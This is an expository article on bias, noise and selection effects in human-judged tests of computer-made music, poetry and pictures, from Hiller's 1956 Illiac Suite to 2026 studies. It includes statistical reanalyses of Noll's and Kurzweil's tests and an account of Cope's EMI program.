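# Evaluator bias in seventy years of human-judged tests of machine creativity

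## What the tests are and how they began

In a human-judged test of machine creativity, people assess music, pictures, poems or prose made by a computer, often alongside work by human artists. Such tests have been held since the 1950s, in settings ranging from public concerts to controlled experiments. Some organisers want to know how good the machine's work is, while others are more interested in the judges, for instance in whether readers rate a poem lower once they learn that software wrote it.

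Both groups have to rely on human judges because creative work has no correct answer to check it against. A chess program wins or loses and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of anyone's opinion, but there is no comparable test for a string quartet. The early machines could not grade their own work either. *Science Shapes Tomorrow*, a popular book of 1962 that the blog Jot101 summarises, held that a machine might well write a perfect sonnet but would not be a great poet until it could tell that sonnet from drivel. Human judges therefore serve as the measuring instrument in these tests, and any error in their judgment affects the result directly.

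In blind judging, the organiser does not tell the judges whether a person or a machine made the work. Judges sometimes work it out anyway, perhaps from a stock phrase or a hand with six fingers, which is called unblinding. In labelled judging, the organiser names a maker, truthfully or not. False labels let an experimenter give the same poem to two groups, telling one that a poet wrote it and the other that a program did. The difference between the two groups' ratings is the label effect. Since both groups read the same words, only the label or a chance difference between the groups can explain it.

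An expert judge, such as a composer listening to a quartet, has professional training or standing in the art in question. A lay judge has no such training, and in recent studies is often someone paid a small fee to answer surveys online. Researchers draw the line in different places, so a person who counts as an expert in one study could count as a lay judge in another.

### Bias, noise and shifting standards

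To help separate the ways a test can go wrong, we can write one judge's rating of a work as *r = q + b + e*. The term *q* is the average rating the work would get if nothing distorted the judging, *b* is an error that all the judges share, and *e* is the individual judge's random variation on the day.

The shared error *b* is bias. Suppose that listeners who are told that a melody came from a computer each take one point off on a seven-point scale, and that they have no good reason to (people dispute whether they do). Averaging their ratings doesn't remove the error, so ten thousand such listeners will produce a very precise figure that is one point too low.

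Noise, the *e* in the formula, is easier to reduce because it shrinks as more ratings are averaged. A listener might give the melody a 4 before lunch and a 6 after it, and different listeners also disagree at random. If their ratings have a standard deviation of σ and their errors are independent, noise will typically shift the average of *n* ratings by about σ/√*n*. With a σ of 1.5 points, that is 0.5 points for nine judges and 0.15 for a hundred.

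Changing the standard after a test can spoil the result even if every rating is sound. For example, an organiser might announce that a program will succeed if listeners cannot tell its chorales from a student's, and then, when they cannot, say that real success would mean moving them to tears. This changes the verdict without any change in the ratings. It is reasonable to set a harder test next time, but not to re-mark the old test by the new standard.

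### The *Illiac Suite*

Lejaren Hiller was a research chemist at the University of Illinois who had studied composition at Princeton. In the mid-1950s he was using the university's computer, the Illiac, to study rubber molecules, with a program that generated random chains within geometrical limits. Hiller recalled in a 1983 interview, excerpted in the library exhibition text *Lejaren A. Hiller* (Bewley, 2004), that the project started with the idea that he could replace the geometry of carbon bonds with the rules of strict counterpoint, the traditional discipline for combining melodies. He talked another chemist, Leonard Isaacson, into helping, and they worked on it at night.

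In the method Hiller and Isaacson (1959) describe in *Experimental Music*, the computer generated random whole numbers, each standing for a note, at up to about a thousand a second. It used arithmetic to check each number against the rules in force, kept those that passed and replaced those that failed. If no note fit, the program erased part of the piece and started again.

Each of the four movements records an experiment. The first progresses from single melodies of three to twelve notes to four-part settings. The second begins with random notes from the white keys of the piano and adds rules of counterpoint section by section, so a listener can hear the music become more orderly. In the third, the computer also determined rhythm, loudness and manner of playing. In the fourth, the computer drew each melodic interval from a table of probabilities, without a rejection step. In some passages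 the probabilities depended on the previous interval, a process called a Markov chain.

The Illiac produced far more music than the score could hold, and the two men chose from it by rule. For the opening of the first movement they took every tenth melody. Elsewhere they used the beginning or end of a batch, or selected with a table of random numbers. They wanted average specimens, and they described the suite as "a laboratory notebook" rather than a work of art. A listener could therefore take it as a fair sample of what the program did, unlike a demonstration that includes only the best outputs.

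How much the humans added is harder to pin down, because Hiller and Isaacson, both chemists, gave two different accounts. In the foreword to *Illiac Suite for String Quartet*, the score of 1957, they admitted to choosing the form of the movements, setting the speeds and moving some parts by an octave. Their book two years later adds that they chose the metres, wrote the loudness markings of the last movement, thinned parts of that movement from four voices to two, and inserted two plucked chords in the first. Anyone who admired the contrasts of loud and soft in the last movement was therefore admiring their work, not the computer's. In the foreword the cello part goes down one octave and the violins go up one, whereas in the book the cello goes down two and the violins mostly stay where they were.

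Hiller needed a recording to play at a computing conference in Los Angeles at the end of August 1956, so he arranged a performance. On 9 August, a cellist from the university's resident quartet and three graduate students played the first three movements in Urbana, without the third movement's coda, which Hiller and Isaacson had not finished. The audience could easily have known that a computer was involved in composing the music, because a local newspaper had announced a month earlier that a "mechanical brain" was taking up composition. The day after the concert, the United Press agency put out a story that ran in papers across the country.

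Hiller remembered going from total obscurity to the front pages and meeting great hostility from musicians, with very few exceptions, among them his old teacher, the composer Milton Babbitt. By his account in Bewley, people took him for a chemist who had blundered into music and probably could not resolve a dominant seventh chord, a textbook exercise in harmony. This is an aggrieved man's recollection after twenty-seven years and should be treated with caution. Still, the complaints he recalled were almost all about who he was and how he had worked, rather than how the quartet sounded.

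The people who gave their opinions knew that a computer had supplied the notes, and some of them were trained musicians. Nobody ran a controlled test by playing the same movements to a second audience under a human composer's name, putting a student's counterpoint on the programme for comparison, or asking the listeners a common question and counting the answers. It is therefore impossible now to separate dislike of the music from dislike of the idea of computer-generated music.

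Other programmers of the time judged the output themselves. Frederick Brooks belonged to a group of Harvard graduate students who used a computer to analyse hymn tunes and write new ones. New Music USA's *Automation Divine* quotes his later remark that they "got stuff you could pass off on any choir". A blind test would have been a good way to check that claim.

### Early computer poetry

Poetry followed within a few years. In 1959 Theo Lutz, a student in Germany, published sentences that a Zuse Z 22 computer had assembled at random from words in Kafka's novel *The Castle*. *IBM Poetry* (2017), an article on constraint in computer verse, treats these as the earliest computer poems. They appeared in a journal, and its readers knew that a computer had produced them.

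Engineers at Librascope, a company in Glendale, California, wanted to communicate with machines in plain English, and they built a verse generator that became known as Auto-Beatnik. According to a 1962 magazine account in *Auto Beatnik*, an entry in ELMCIP's database of electronic literature, the first version filled 32 grammatical patterns with words from a vocabulary of 850. A later version had 128 patterns and about 3,500 words. A typical line is "All children are small and crusty". *LIFE* magazine reported in March 1961, in an item that Jot101 transcribes, that a bearded scientist had read some of the poems to unsuspecting customers in a Los Angeles coffeehouse, and that they became "quite stirred up with admiration".

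This is the closest of the early episodes to blind judging, but it is weak evidence. It comes from a jokey magazine paragraph that gives neither the number of listeners nor any question they were asked. The scientist read only some of the poems, with no human poet's work for comparison. People in a coffeehouse who hear a bearded man recite verse will assume that a person wrote it, so the setting in effect falsely labeled the poems as human work. The listeners may also have been applauding the performance.

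The press soon turned to mockery. *Time* ran a piece on Auto-Beatnik in May 1962, which *IBM Poetry* counts as the first mention of computer poetry in the North American mainstream media, although the *LIFE* item appeared fourteen months earlier. But the *Time* writer noticed that with a drastically smaller vocabulary, the same subject words recurred, so the machine seemed to stick to a topic. The coherence a listener heard could therefore come from a short word list.

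Marie Borroff, a Yale English professor and poet, also judged computer verse, but it came from her own program. She gave a computer some simple grammar, a few stanza patterns and 950 words that she had picked by dropping a finger blindly onto anthologies. Time's *Programmed Poetry* reports that she found some of the imagery "strikingly effective" and observed that the machine seemed obsessed with earthworms and caterpillars. The article itself describes the poetry as flawed and full of silly similes. Unlike the coffeehouse customers, who presumably lacked her training, Borroff knew the source of the verse. No one in these episodes gave the work to trained judges without telling them where it came from.

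### Landmark tests, 1956 to 2026

Tests with fixed conditions and set questions began in the 1960s, when the engineer A. Michael Noll showed staff at Bell Telephone Laboratories a Mondrian and a computer's imitation of one. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces, one by Bach, one by the music theorist Steve Larson and one by David Cope's music program. David Moffat and Martin Kelly tested musicians and non-musicians in 2006.

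Most of the other well-known tests date from the era of large language and image models, when it became easy to produce material and find judges online. Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink used poems in 2021, as did Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in 2024. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) and the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) used pictures. Tuhin Chakrabarty worked with two different teams on prose, in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, literary prize juries unintentionally became judges of this kind when doubts arose about whether a person or a machine had written some of the entries.

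| Year | Test | Art form | Who judged | Blind or labelled | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | *Illiac Suite* concert | Music | Concert audience, press, musicians | Labelled | None set |
| By 1961 | Auto-Beatnik reading | Poetry | Coffeehouse customers | Blind | None set |
| 1966 | Noll | Pictures | Bell Laboratories staff | Blind | Which is the computer's? Which do you prefer? |
| 1997 | Cope's program | Music | University audience | Blind | Which piece is by Bach, which by Larson, which by the program? |
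| 2006 | Moffat and Kelly | Music | Musicians and non-musicians | Both | Person or computer? How much do you like it? |
| 2021 | Köbis and Mossink | Poetry | Lay judges online | Both | Which poem do you prefer? Which did a person write? |
| 2023 | Bellaiche and colleagues | Pictures | Lay judges online | Labelled | How likeable, beautiful, profound and valuable is it? |
| 2024 | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Short stories | Creative-writing experts | Blind | Does the story pass each of a set of creativity tests? |
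| 2024 | Porter and Machery | Poetry | Lay judges online | Both | Person or AI? How good is it? |
| 2024 | Alexander | Pictures | Readers of his blog | Blind | Person or AI? |
| 2025 | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary prose | Expert and lay readers | Blind | Which passage is better written? Which is closer to the author's style? |
| 2026 | Literary prizes | Literature | Prize juries | Blind | Which entry should win? |

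In at least half of these tests, nobody set out to recruit experts. Noll used available colleagues, Alexander used readers of his blog, and the two poetry studies and the Bellaiche experiment used lay judges recruited online. That is sensible for studying what the general public enjoys or can detect, but it limits the conclusions. When lay readers fail to tell a program's poems from a poet's, the finding applies to readers like them and does not support headlines about what "people" in general can tell. Another ten thousand lay readers would reduce the noise but would not show how a working poet would have done.

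## Choosing the question judges answer

An organiser can ask judges who made a work, which of two works they prefer, or how good a work is. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others. The philosopher Margaret Boden proposed in 2010 that an art program would pass the Turing test if people could not distinguish its work from a person's "and/or" saw as much aesthetic value in it. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) takes up this definition. A program can easily meet one of its two conditions and fail the other.

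Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, give the example of a model trained on students' work. If listeners cannot tell its music from a student's, that does not make either good. Conversely, a program could well write pieces that everybody recognises as a machine's and enjoys anyway. Loughran and O'Neill (2016), in *Generative Music Evaluation*, ask why anyone should limit music software to a human standard.

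Preference and quality are easier to confuse, but a person can like a song and still think it is bad. Gajewska asked 46 Polish students of cognitive science and computer science to rate the aesthetic value of four pictures, two of them by AI. The scale ran from "I do not like this image at all" to "I like this image very much". She concludes that AI art matches human art aesthetically, but the students had only reported how much they liked each picture. Organisers who want to measure quality often use expert panels, whose members may disagree.

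### Noll's computer Mondrian

In his 1966 test at Bell Laboratories, Noll asked the same people two of the three questions about the same pair of pictures. One was Piet Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* of 1917, a roughly circular field of short vertical and horizontal black bars. The other came from an IBM 7094 computer, which Noll programmed to scatter similar bars at random within a circle. He shortened the bars near the top, as Mondrian had, and adjusted the program by trial and error until the pictures looked reasonably similar. He then photocopied both so that print quality would not reveal which one the computer had made.

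Noll (1966), in *Human or Machine*, showed the copies to 100 people with little or no artistic training. All but two were Bell employees, from typists to physicists. In one questionnaire, he told them that a computer had made one of the pictures and asked which. In another, he asked which picture they "most strongly liked or preferred". Only 28 identified the computer's picture, and 59 preferred it.

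A score of 28% is more informative than 50% would have been. If the 100 subjects had been guessing, about half would have been right, and a result as lopsided as 28 to 72 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. They could evidently see a difference between the pictures, but most misread it in the same way. Their written reasons suggest that the non-technical staff in particular associated randomness with human creativity and expected a machine to be orderly, so they picked the Mondrian, the more orderly picture, as the machine's. A score of 50% could have meant that people saw nothing to go on, or that half of them followed a good cue and half a bad one.

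This error is bias rather than noise, but because everyone judged the same two pictures, it is unclear how far it extends beyond them. A different Mondrian or another run of the program might have produced a different result.

The preference result is weaker than Noll reported. He calls 59 to 41 significant at the 0.05 level, but that holds only for a one-sided test, which measures the chance of 59 or more votes for the computer's picture (about 0.04) and not the chance of an equally large win for Mondrian. He gave no reason to expect the computer to win, so a two-sided test is appropriate, and it gives about 0.09. The art magazine Studio International (1967) nevertheless reported the 59% as the result of "a fascinating experiment".

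Noll reported a chi-square of 149.8 for his comparison of technical with non-technical staff, which cannot be right. Chi-square measures how strongly two classifications go together, and for a table with two rows and two columns it cannot exceed the number of subjects, here 100. His percentages imply that 24 of 69 technical staff and 4 of 31 non-technical staff identified the computer's picture. That gives a chi-square of about 5.1, or 4.1 with Yates' correction, an adjustment for small tables that Noll used elsewhere. Either value is significant at the 0.05 level but falls far short of the 0.001 level he claimed. The same arithmetic reproduces his figure of 5.452 for the link between liking abstract art and preferring the computer's picture, so 149.8 is probably a slip. Noll correctly described the technical staff as closer to pure guessing, but 24 out of 69 is still clearly worse than guessing.

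Noll also varied the order of the questions. Half the subjects stated their preference first, when they knew only that the experiment was about abstract art. The other half stated it just after learning that one of the pictures came from a computer. Noll reported a chi-square of zero, which fits only a split of 30 votes for the computer's picture from one half and 29 from the other. He concluded that the knowledge had not biased anyone.

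Noll never told his subjects which picture was which, so his experiment did not test the effect of labels. Most of them would have attributed the Mondrian to the computer. He showed that a computer's involvement in one of the two pictures made no difference to this group, but he cautioned that artists, or people less used to technology, might have reacted differently.

Another problem with asking "human or machine?" is that the answer may be both. Noll wrote that people had conceived both patterns and that the computer was only a medium under his control. Schubbach argues in *AI and Art* that viewers could take the question at face value only after a great deal of human work had gone into the picture and was no longer visible.

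### ChatGPT and the famous poets

Porter and Machery, of the University of Pittsburgh, asked similar questions about poetry in 2024. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT-3.5 write five short poems in the style of each poet. According to Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, they used the first five it produced, whatever their quality. The model was already dated when their paper came out, so the results don't show what a frontier model can write now.

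In the first experiment, as Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* describes it, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one named poet and five ChatGPT imitations, and said which were which. The Decoder's *People prefer AI poetry to Shakespeare when they don't know it's AI* reports that they were right 46.6% of the time, though it gives the number of answers, 16,340, as the number of participants. Because half the poems were ChatGPT's, the readers' overall success rates on the two kinds of poem add up to 93.2%. They therefore called ChatGPT's poems human about 7 percentage points more often than the poets' poems.

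In the second experiment, another 696 people rated the quality of ten poems on 14 scales, such as beauty, rhythm, originality and profundity. Porter and Machery told one third of them that a person had written the poems, another third that an AI had, and the rest nothing. The readers who were told nothing rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average than the human-written ones. Readers who were told that a person had written the poems gave higher ratings than those who were told that an AI had, regardless of who had actually written them.

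As in Noll's 1966 experiment, judges in 2024 seem to have shared a wrong cue, but the opposite one. They took incomprehensibility, rather than order, as the sign of a machine, yet they used versions of "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than the AI ones. The poem they most often mistook for AI was T.S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", which one reader thought could not have come "from someone that has feelings". People's idea of what a machine would do had changed, so identification tests decades apart do not measure machines against a fixed standard.

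Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to the paper's title, which calls AI poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry. He devised a crude rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88% of the ChatGPT poems and 88% of the human ones. He wrote it after studying those same poems, so these figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, but it also correctly classifies as human 85% of the 702 poems in a standard anthology. The readers could therefore have noticed the difference, but they did not know what to look for. More than half described themselves as not very familiar with poetry, and two thirds did not know their assigned poet at all. Davis expects that seeing five examples of each kind beforehand would have greatly raised their scores.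 That seems likely, although the readers who reported more experience of poetry did no better than the others.

He also found that one of the Chaucer imitations is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing, so a reader who correctly attributed it to a human poet was marked wrong.

In Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death*, the poet Jen Benka cites the researchers' admission that their participants found the task very difficult and answered partly at random. Random answers pull a score towards 50%, so they cannot explain why this one fell below 50%, but they do make the shared error among readers who were trying look weaker than it was. Benka also suspects that regular rhyme accounts for some of ChatGPT's high ratings. She names rhyme as one of the rated qualities, but it is not among the 14 that Davis lists. Her suspicion could still be correct, since someone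 who likes rhyme may well rate a rhyming poem higher for rhythm or sound.

Davis accepts that readers liked the AI poems better and, like Porter and Machery, thinks this is because they were easier to understand. He still considers a real Whitman poem in the set "incomparably the better poem" when compared with its imitation, but allows that preferring the cheerful, shallow imitation may be perfectly reasonable. If he is right, the second experiment asked readers about quality but largely measured their enjoyment. Scales named "profound" and "original" don't prevent this, because a reader who has not understood a poem has little basis for scoring its profundity except whether it was pleasant to read.

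### Ability and habit in identification tests

Headlines about identification tests often give the share of machine works that passed as human, but that number can't be interpreted without the share of human works that judges called human. Suppose that 80% of a program's poems pass. If the judges also call 80% of human poems human, they cannot tell the two apart and tend to answer "human" regardless. If they call 98% of human poems human, they can tell the two apart fairly well but are reluctant to answer "machine".

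Signal detection theory separates the ability from the habit. It needs two proportions: the hit rate *H*, the share of machine works that judges call a machine's, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of human works that they call a machine's. From these we calculate

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity, *d′*, is zero when judges cannot discriminate and rises as they get better at it. The criterion, *c*, is positive when they lean towards answering "human" and negative when they lean towards "machine".

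The inventor Ray Kurzweil published enough detail about an early poetry test for us to do the sum. His program, the Cybernetic Poet, analysed poems by human authors and wrote new stanzas from the word sequences it found. Kurzweil, in *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, mixed 16 of its stanzas with 12 by Shelley, Eliot, William Carlos Williams and himself, and asked 13 adults and three children to mark each one C or H. The adults were right 63% of the time and the children 48%. (Lecture notes for a 2010 course on algorithmic music, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Chapter 24. Meeting 24, Discussion*, give 48% as the result for all 16 judges.)

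Together, the judges gave 270 correct answers out of 448, or 60%. That is only slightly better than the 57% they would have scored by answering "computer" every time, since more than half the stanzas were the computer's. The table therefore reports the human and computer stanzas separately. It also includes a survey from *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, in which 32 listeners heard eight excerpts by people and eight by Jukebox, a music generator.

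| Judges | Machine work called machine's (*H*) | Human work called machine's (*F*) | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented panel that cannot tell | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Invented panel that can tell | 20% | 2% | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| Kurzweil's 16 judges | 148 of 256 (58%) | 70 of 192 (36%) | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Jukebox listeners | 180 of 256 (70%) | 99 of 256 (39%) | 0.82 | −0.12 |

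Kurzweil's judges had some ability to discriminate and almost no bias towards either answer. Pooling judges with different biases usually makes *d′* slightly smaller than it is for a typical judge, and with only 16 judges the second decimal place is meaningless. The Jukebox listeners discriminated better and leaned slightly towards answering "AI". *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox* suggests that faults in the sound helped listeners identify some AI excerpts, and that unusual chords led them to suspect some human pieces. The listeners also rated the human music as more musical, by 3.83 to 2.85, so in this case the machine failed both the identification test and the musicality comparison.

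The criterion can be much more biased than this. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares people with AI models as judges of portraits. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 96.2% of the AI images but also labeled 68.2% of the real photographs as AI. The human observers identified 84.7% of the AI images and mislabeled 14.3% of the real photographs. By the formulas above, the people had a higher *d′* than the model (about 2.1 against 1.3), despite their lower hit rate.

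The distinction also matters for claims that training helps people spot AI. A session that shows mostly AI images might simply teach people to say "AI" more often. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) addresses this concern, because its session used 50 AI images and only seven real ones. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved slightly towards "AI", a change that could easily have been chance.

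When judges see works in pairs, as Noll's did, they cannot answer "human" every time out of habit, because they must attribute one of the two works to a machine. They may still favour the work shown first or on the left. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which applies signal detection to conversations with AI, uses the criterion to measure that tendency. Noll controlled for it by alternating which picture he labelled A and which B. His subjects' sensitivity (*d′*) comes out at about −0.8, and a negative value indicates that judges shared a misleading cue. A *d′* of zero is ambiguous, because good and bad cues may have cancelled out. The simplest way to check is to ask judges for their reasons.

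### Why these are not Turing's test

Kurzweil called his quiz a "domain-specific Turing test", and many later organisers have borrowed the name. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The judge can ask about anything, follow up a strange answer and set traps. Turing predicted that by about the end of the century, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

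Christopher Ariza, a composer and music technologist, argued in 2009 that musical versions of Turing's test lack what made the original a strong test. He called them "toy tests", a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who held that Turing's test requires a machine to match everything a person can do in conversation and that anything less is a toy. Ariza described two. In the Musical Directive Toy Test, the judge gives an instruction and two hidden composers, one of them a machine, respond with music. In the Musical Output Toy Test, the judge only listens to finished pieces. Nearly all real experiments use this second format, in which the listener cannot ask the composer anything and the organiser has often chosen the pieces.

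In conversation, a questioner can also catch replies that are plainly wrong or beside the point. Music has no such replies, so listeners judge by taste and by what they expect computer music to sound like. The MIT notes, which outline these arguments, state that the computer reportedly won every musical test anyone has carried out, and raise the question of whether such a test is "testing the machine at all".

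They also mention a test by the composer David Soldier, who recorded children aged two to nine making sounds on instruments they did not know how to play. He asked five musically sophisticated adults to distinguish these recordings from free jazz by Ornette Coleman and others, and they were right in five trials out of eight. The experiment was tiny, but nobody would conclude from it that the children were as skilled as Coleman, and the same caution should apply if a computer did equally well.

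The run of wins may also have a statistical cause. Lerch and colleagues point out that researchers commonly test for a difference between human and machine music and count it as a success when they don't find one. Small experiments often miss real differences. If 20 listeners who would be right 65% of the time in the long run each gave one answer, an ordinary two-sided test at the 0.05 level would miss their ability about three times in four, and the machine would "pass".

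Identification tests are still useful when a program is meant to imitate a style. If a program writes chorales in Bach's style, it makes sense to ask whether listeners who know Bach can pick out the imitations. Lerch and colleagues recommend such tests for checking that music meets the baseline of a style. *Towards Evaluation of Autonomously Generated Musical Compositions* (2022) similarly draws on Ariza to argue that the method seems valid only when a system is meant to imitate existing works. The test is a poor fit for more original work because a program can improve its score by being more ordinary.

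### Asking the same judges more than one question

Judges do not keep the three questions fully separate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed answers from 11,123 readers who took Scott Alexander's 2024 picture test. The readers said whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, and also named a favourite. They called their own favourite human-made 77% of the time, while others called the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. The gap was about as large when an AI had made the favourite.

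The readers chose their favourites last, so some may have picked from the pictures they had already decided were human. That cannot explain the same pattern in Porter and Machery's data, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. Chen and colleagues found that for each extra point on the seven-point quality scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person wrote the poem. People may reason that such a moving work must have a human mind behind it, or they may enjoy a work more because they already suspect that it has, but these data cannot show which.

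A work's actual origin and the origin viewers believe it has can therefore affect ratings in opposite ways. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated artworks*, viewers could not reliably tell AI images from human ones and liked the AI images more. Chen and colleagues, reviewing the same experiment, note that viewers also gave lower ratings to the images they believed were AI-made.

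Noll found no such link. We can reconstruct the counts from his totals. Of the 72 people who took the computer's picture for the Mondrian, 44 preferred it (61%), as did 15 of the 28 who identified it correctly (54%). With so few people, the margin of error on that difference is over 20 points either way, so he could have missed a fairly strong link.

A high "human" score may partly reflect how much people liked the work, and a preference score may partly reflect their guesses about the maker. Changing the order of the questions is probably not enough to separate the two. In 2018, Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues randomised the order for 65 people judging 60 images, and people gave lower ratings to the images they took for computer-made whichever question came first.

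Looking for a machine may also change how people read. At a contest at Dartmouth College in 2016, no computer-written sonnet fooled the judges. *Dartmouth contest shows computers aren't such good poets* (2016) quotes the explanation that the judges "were hunting for machines", unlike someone reading the verse in a greeting card. Putting the identification question and the preference question to separate groups is safer. The preference group should hear nothing about machines beforehand, like the first half of Noll's subjects, and the organiser can ask them at the end whether they suspected a machine.

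## Choosing the works and the human comparison

Before any judge sees or hears a work, the organiser has to decide which of the machine's outputs to show, whether to ask for an imitation or something new, and which human work to set beside it. Any of these choices can determine the result, and the judges cannot correct for them because they never see what the organiser left out.

### Showing the best outputs

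Hiller and Isaacson selected output for the *Illiac Suite* by rule, to get average examples. An organiser who picks by taste shows the best output instead, and we can calculate how much that helps.

Suppose that the quality of a program's outputs follows a normal curve. On average, the best of two outputs will lie 0.56 standard deviations above the program's mean, the best of 10 will lie 1.54 above it and the best of 100 will lie 2.51 above it. These figures assume that the person choosing ranks the outputs exactly as the judges would. If the chooser's ratings and the judges' ratings have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected gain in the judges' eyes is

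*gain* = *ρ* × *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal curve.

| Outputs to choose from | Gain if *ρ* = 1 | Gain if *ρ* = 0.5 | Gain if *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

Suppose a program's poems are on average one standard deviation worse than a group of poets' and equally varied. A random poem by the program will beat a random poem by the poets about 24% of the time. If the organiser shows only the best of every ten poems by the program, and *ρ* is 0.65, the program's average rises by 1.0 standard deviation and matches the poets'. The first few discards matter most, since choosing from ten poems instead of one raises the average more than choosing from a hundred instead of ten.

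Selection often happens in stages. If ten people each submit the best of ten AI pictures they made, and an organiser who shares their taste picks the best submission, the winner is the best of a hundred pictures, although the organiser has looked at only ten. The same arithmetic applies when a company tries many variants of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes the best score.

Allowing several attempts is fair if everyone knows the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet Scott Alexander made in 2022 about image programs. The program would produce ten images for each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. A program that gets a single image right 10% of the time would win him such a bet about 77% of the time. With one image per prompt, he would win less than 1% of the time.

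### Hand-picked poems and filtered pictures

In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2020), the preprint of their 2021 article, Köbis and Mossink measured the effect of selection directly. They had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, continue poems by professionals such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse from their first two lines. One group of judges saw the versions that the two researchers agreed were best, and another saw versions drawn at random from the same outputs. Each judge saw ten pairs, each with a poem by a poet and one by the machine, and could earn €0.50 for a correct answer.

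Judges who saw randomly chosen machine poems identified the origin correctly in 6.55 pairs out of ten. Those who saw hand-picked poems managed 5.37, so selection removed about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. Selection had less effect on what people liked. In a separate sample of 384, judges preferred the human poem in 6.69 comparisons out of ten against random poems and 6.23 against hand-picked ones. Perhaps the researchers could weed out poems with obvious faults but could not find many that readers would enjoy as much as a professional's.

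The paper's subtitle says that people "cannot differentiate" AI poetry from human poetry. This is true, at most, of the hand-picked poems, and even for those the evidence is weak. A score of 5.37 from 96 judges is compatible with a true average from about 5.0 to 5.8. The two-sided test gave a *p*-value of 0.07, just short of significance. Köbis and Mossink had predicted that judges would not exceed chance, so a one-sided test is arguably justified, and it gives about 0.035.

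GPT-2 is long out of date, and later machine poems have passed without selection, as ChatGPT's did in Porter and Machery's experiment.

Alexander filtered both the AI and the human pictures in his 2024 test. In Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, he explains that he discarded AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands. He also avoided most images in the "house style" of the image program DALL-E, since everyone would recognise it. Among human works, he favoured prestigious ones and avoided text, tangled wrestling poses and pop art, because AI handled these badly at the time and they would have revealed which pictures were human. The median score was 60%.

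His list of sources attributes 17 of the 26 AI pictures to two readers of the blog, Ryan Wise and Jack Galler. He had planned 40 pictures but added ten because he received so many good submissions. The makers had presumably discarded their failures before submitting, so the AI pictures had been through at least two rounds of selection.

Alexander accepts that his set does not represent the AI images people usually meet. He concludes only that most people struggle to identify AI art from "subtle differences in style and quality". This conclusion is reasonable, and a filtered set is a sensible way to study the question. However, the 60% result is now historical and hard to compare with later ones. The human observers in the 2026 portrait study did much better, but they were separating AI portraits from photographs, so the difference does not show that people have improved.

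### EMI and the 1997 contest

When a program imitates a known artist, some of the quality that judges hear comes from that artist. The most famous tests of this kind used Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, a program that David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began in 1981. According to the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, he was putting off a piece with a deadline and wanted a program that would write in his own style, so that he could disagree with what it wrote and get started. He later used it to imitate Bach, Mozart, Chopin and others.

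EMI works on the same principle as the musical dice games of the eighteenth century. A composer would write a stock of interchangeable bars, and players threw dice to decide which ones to put together. Cope, however, had to make the method work with music that nobody had meant to be cut up.

*Recombinant Music*, Cope's 1991 article, describes how EMI works in three stages. In the first, EMI looks for what Cope called signatures, short patterns that recur in a composer's works and make the style recognisable. It converts each melody into the steps between its notes, measured in semitones. Two bars of a Mozart sonata become 0, −1, 1, 4, −3, 1 and 0, −1, 1, 3, −2, 1. The bars share fewer than half their notes, but their corresponding steps differ by at most one semitone, so EMI will match them if Cope sets it to tolerate that difference. EMI misses real signatures if the tolerance is too small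 and accepts patterns that aren't characteristic of the composer if it is too large. It then fixes the signatures in place, usually near the ends of phrases, so that the later stages cannot break them up.

In the second stage, the program cuts up the rest of the music and labels each fragment by its harmonic function, for example as a tonic (the home chord) or a dominant (the chord that most strongly leads back to it). It stores fragments with the same label together. In the third stage, EMI takes the sequence of labels from one of the original works, fills each position with a fragment that has the same label, and moves notes up or down to smooth the joins. The new piece therefore follows the harmonic plan of an existing one. A fragment can return to its original position, which is more likely when few fragments share its label.

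*Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* (Hutson, 2003) describes further rules that EMI followed. If EMI placed fragment B after fragment A, B had to begin with the notes that had followed A in the original. EMI also applied a kind of grammar, based on musical tension, to single chords, phrases and longer sections.

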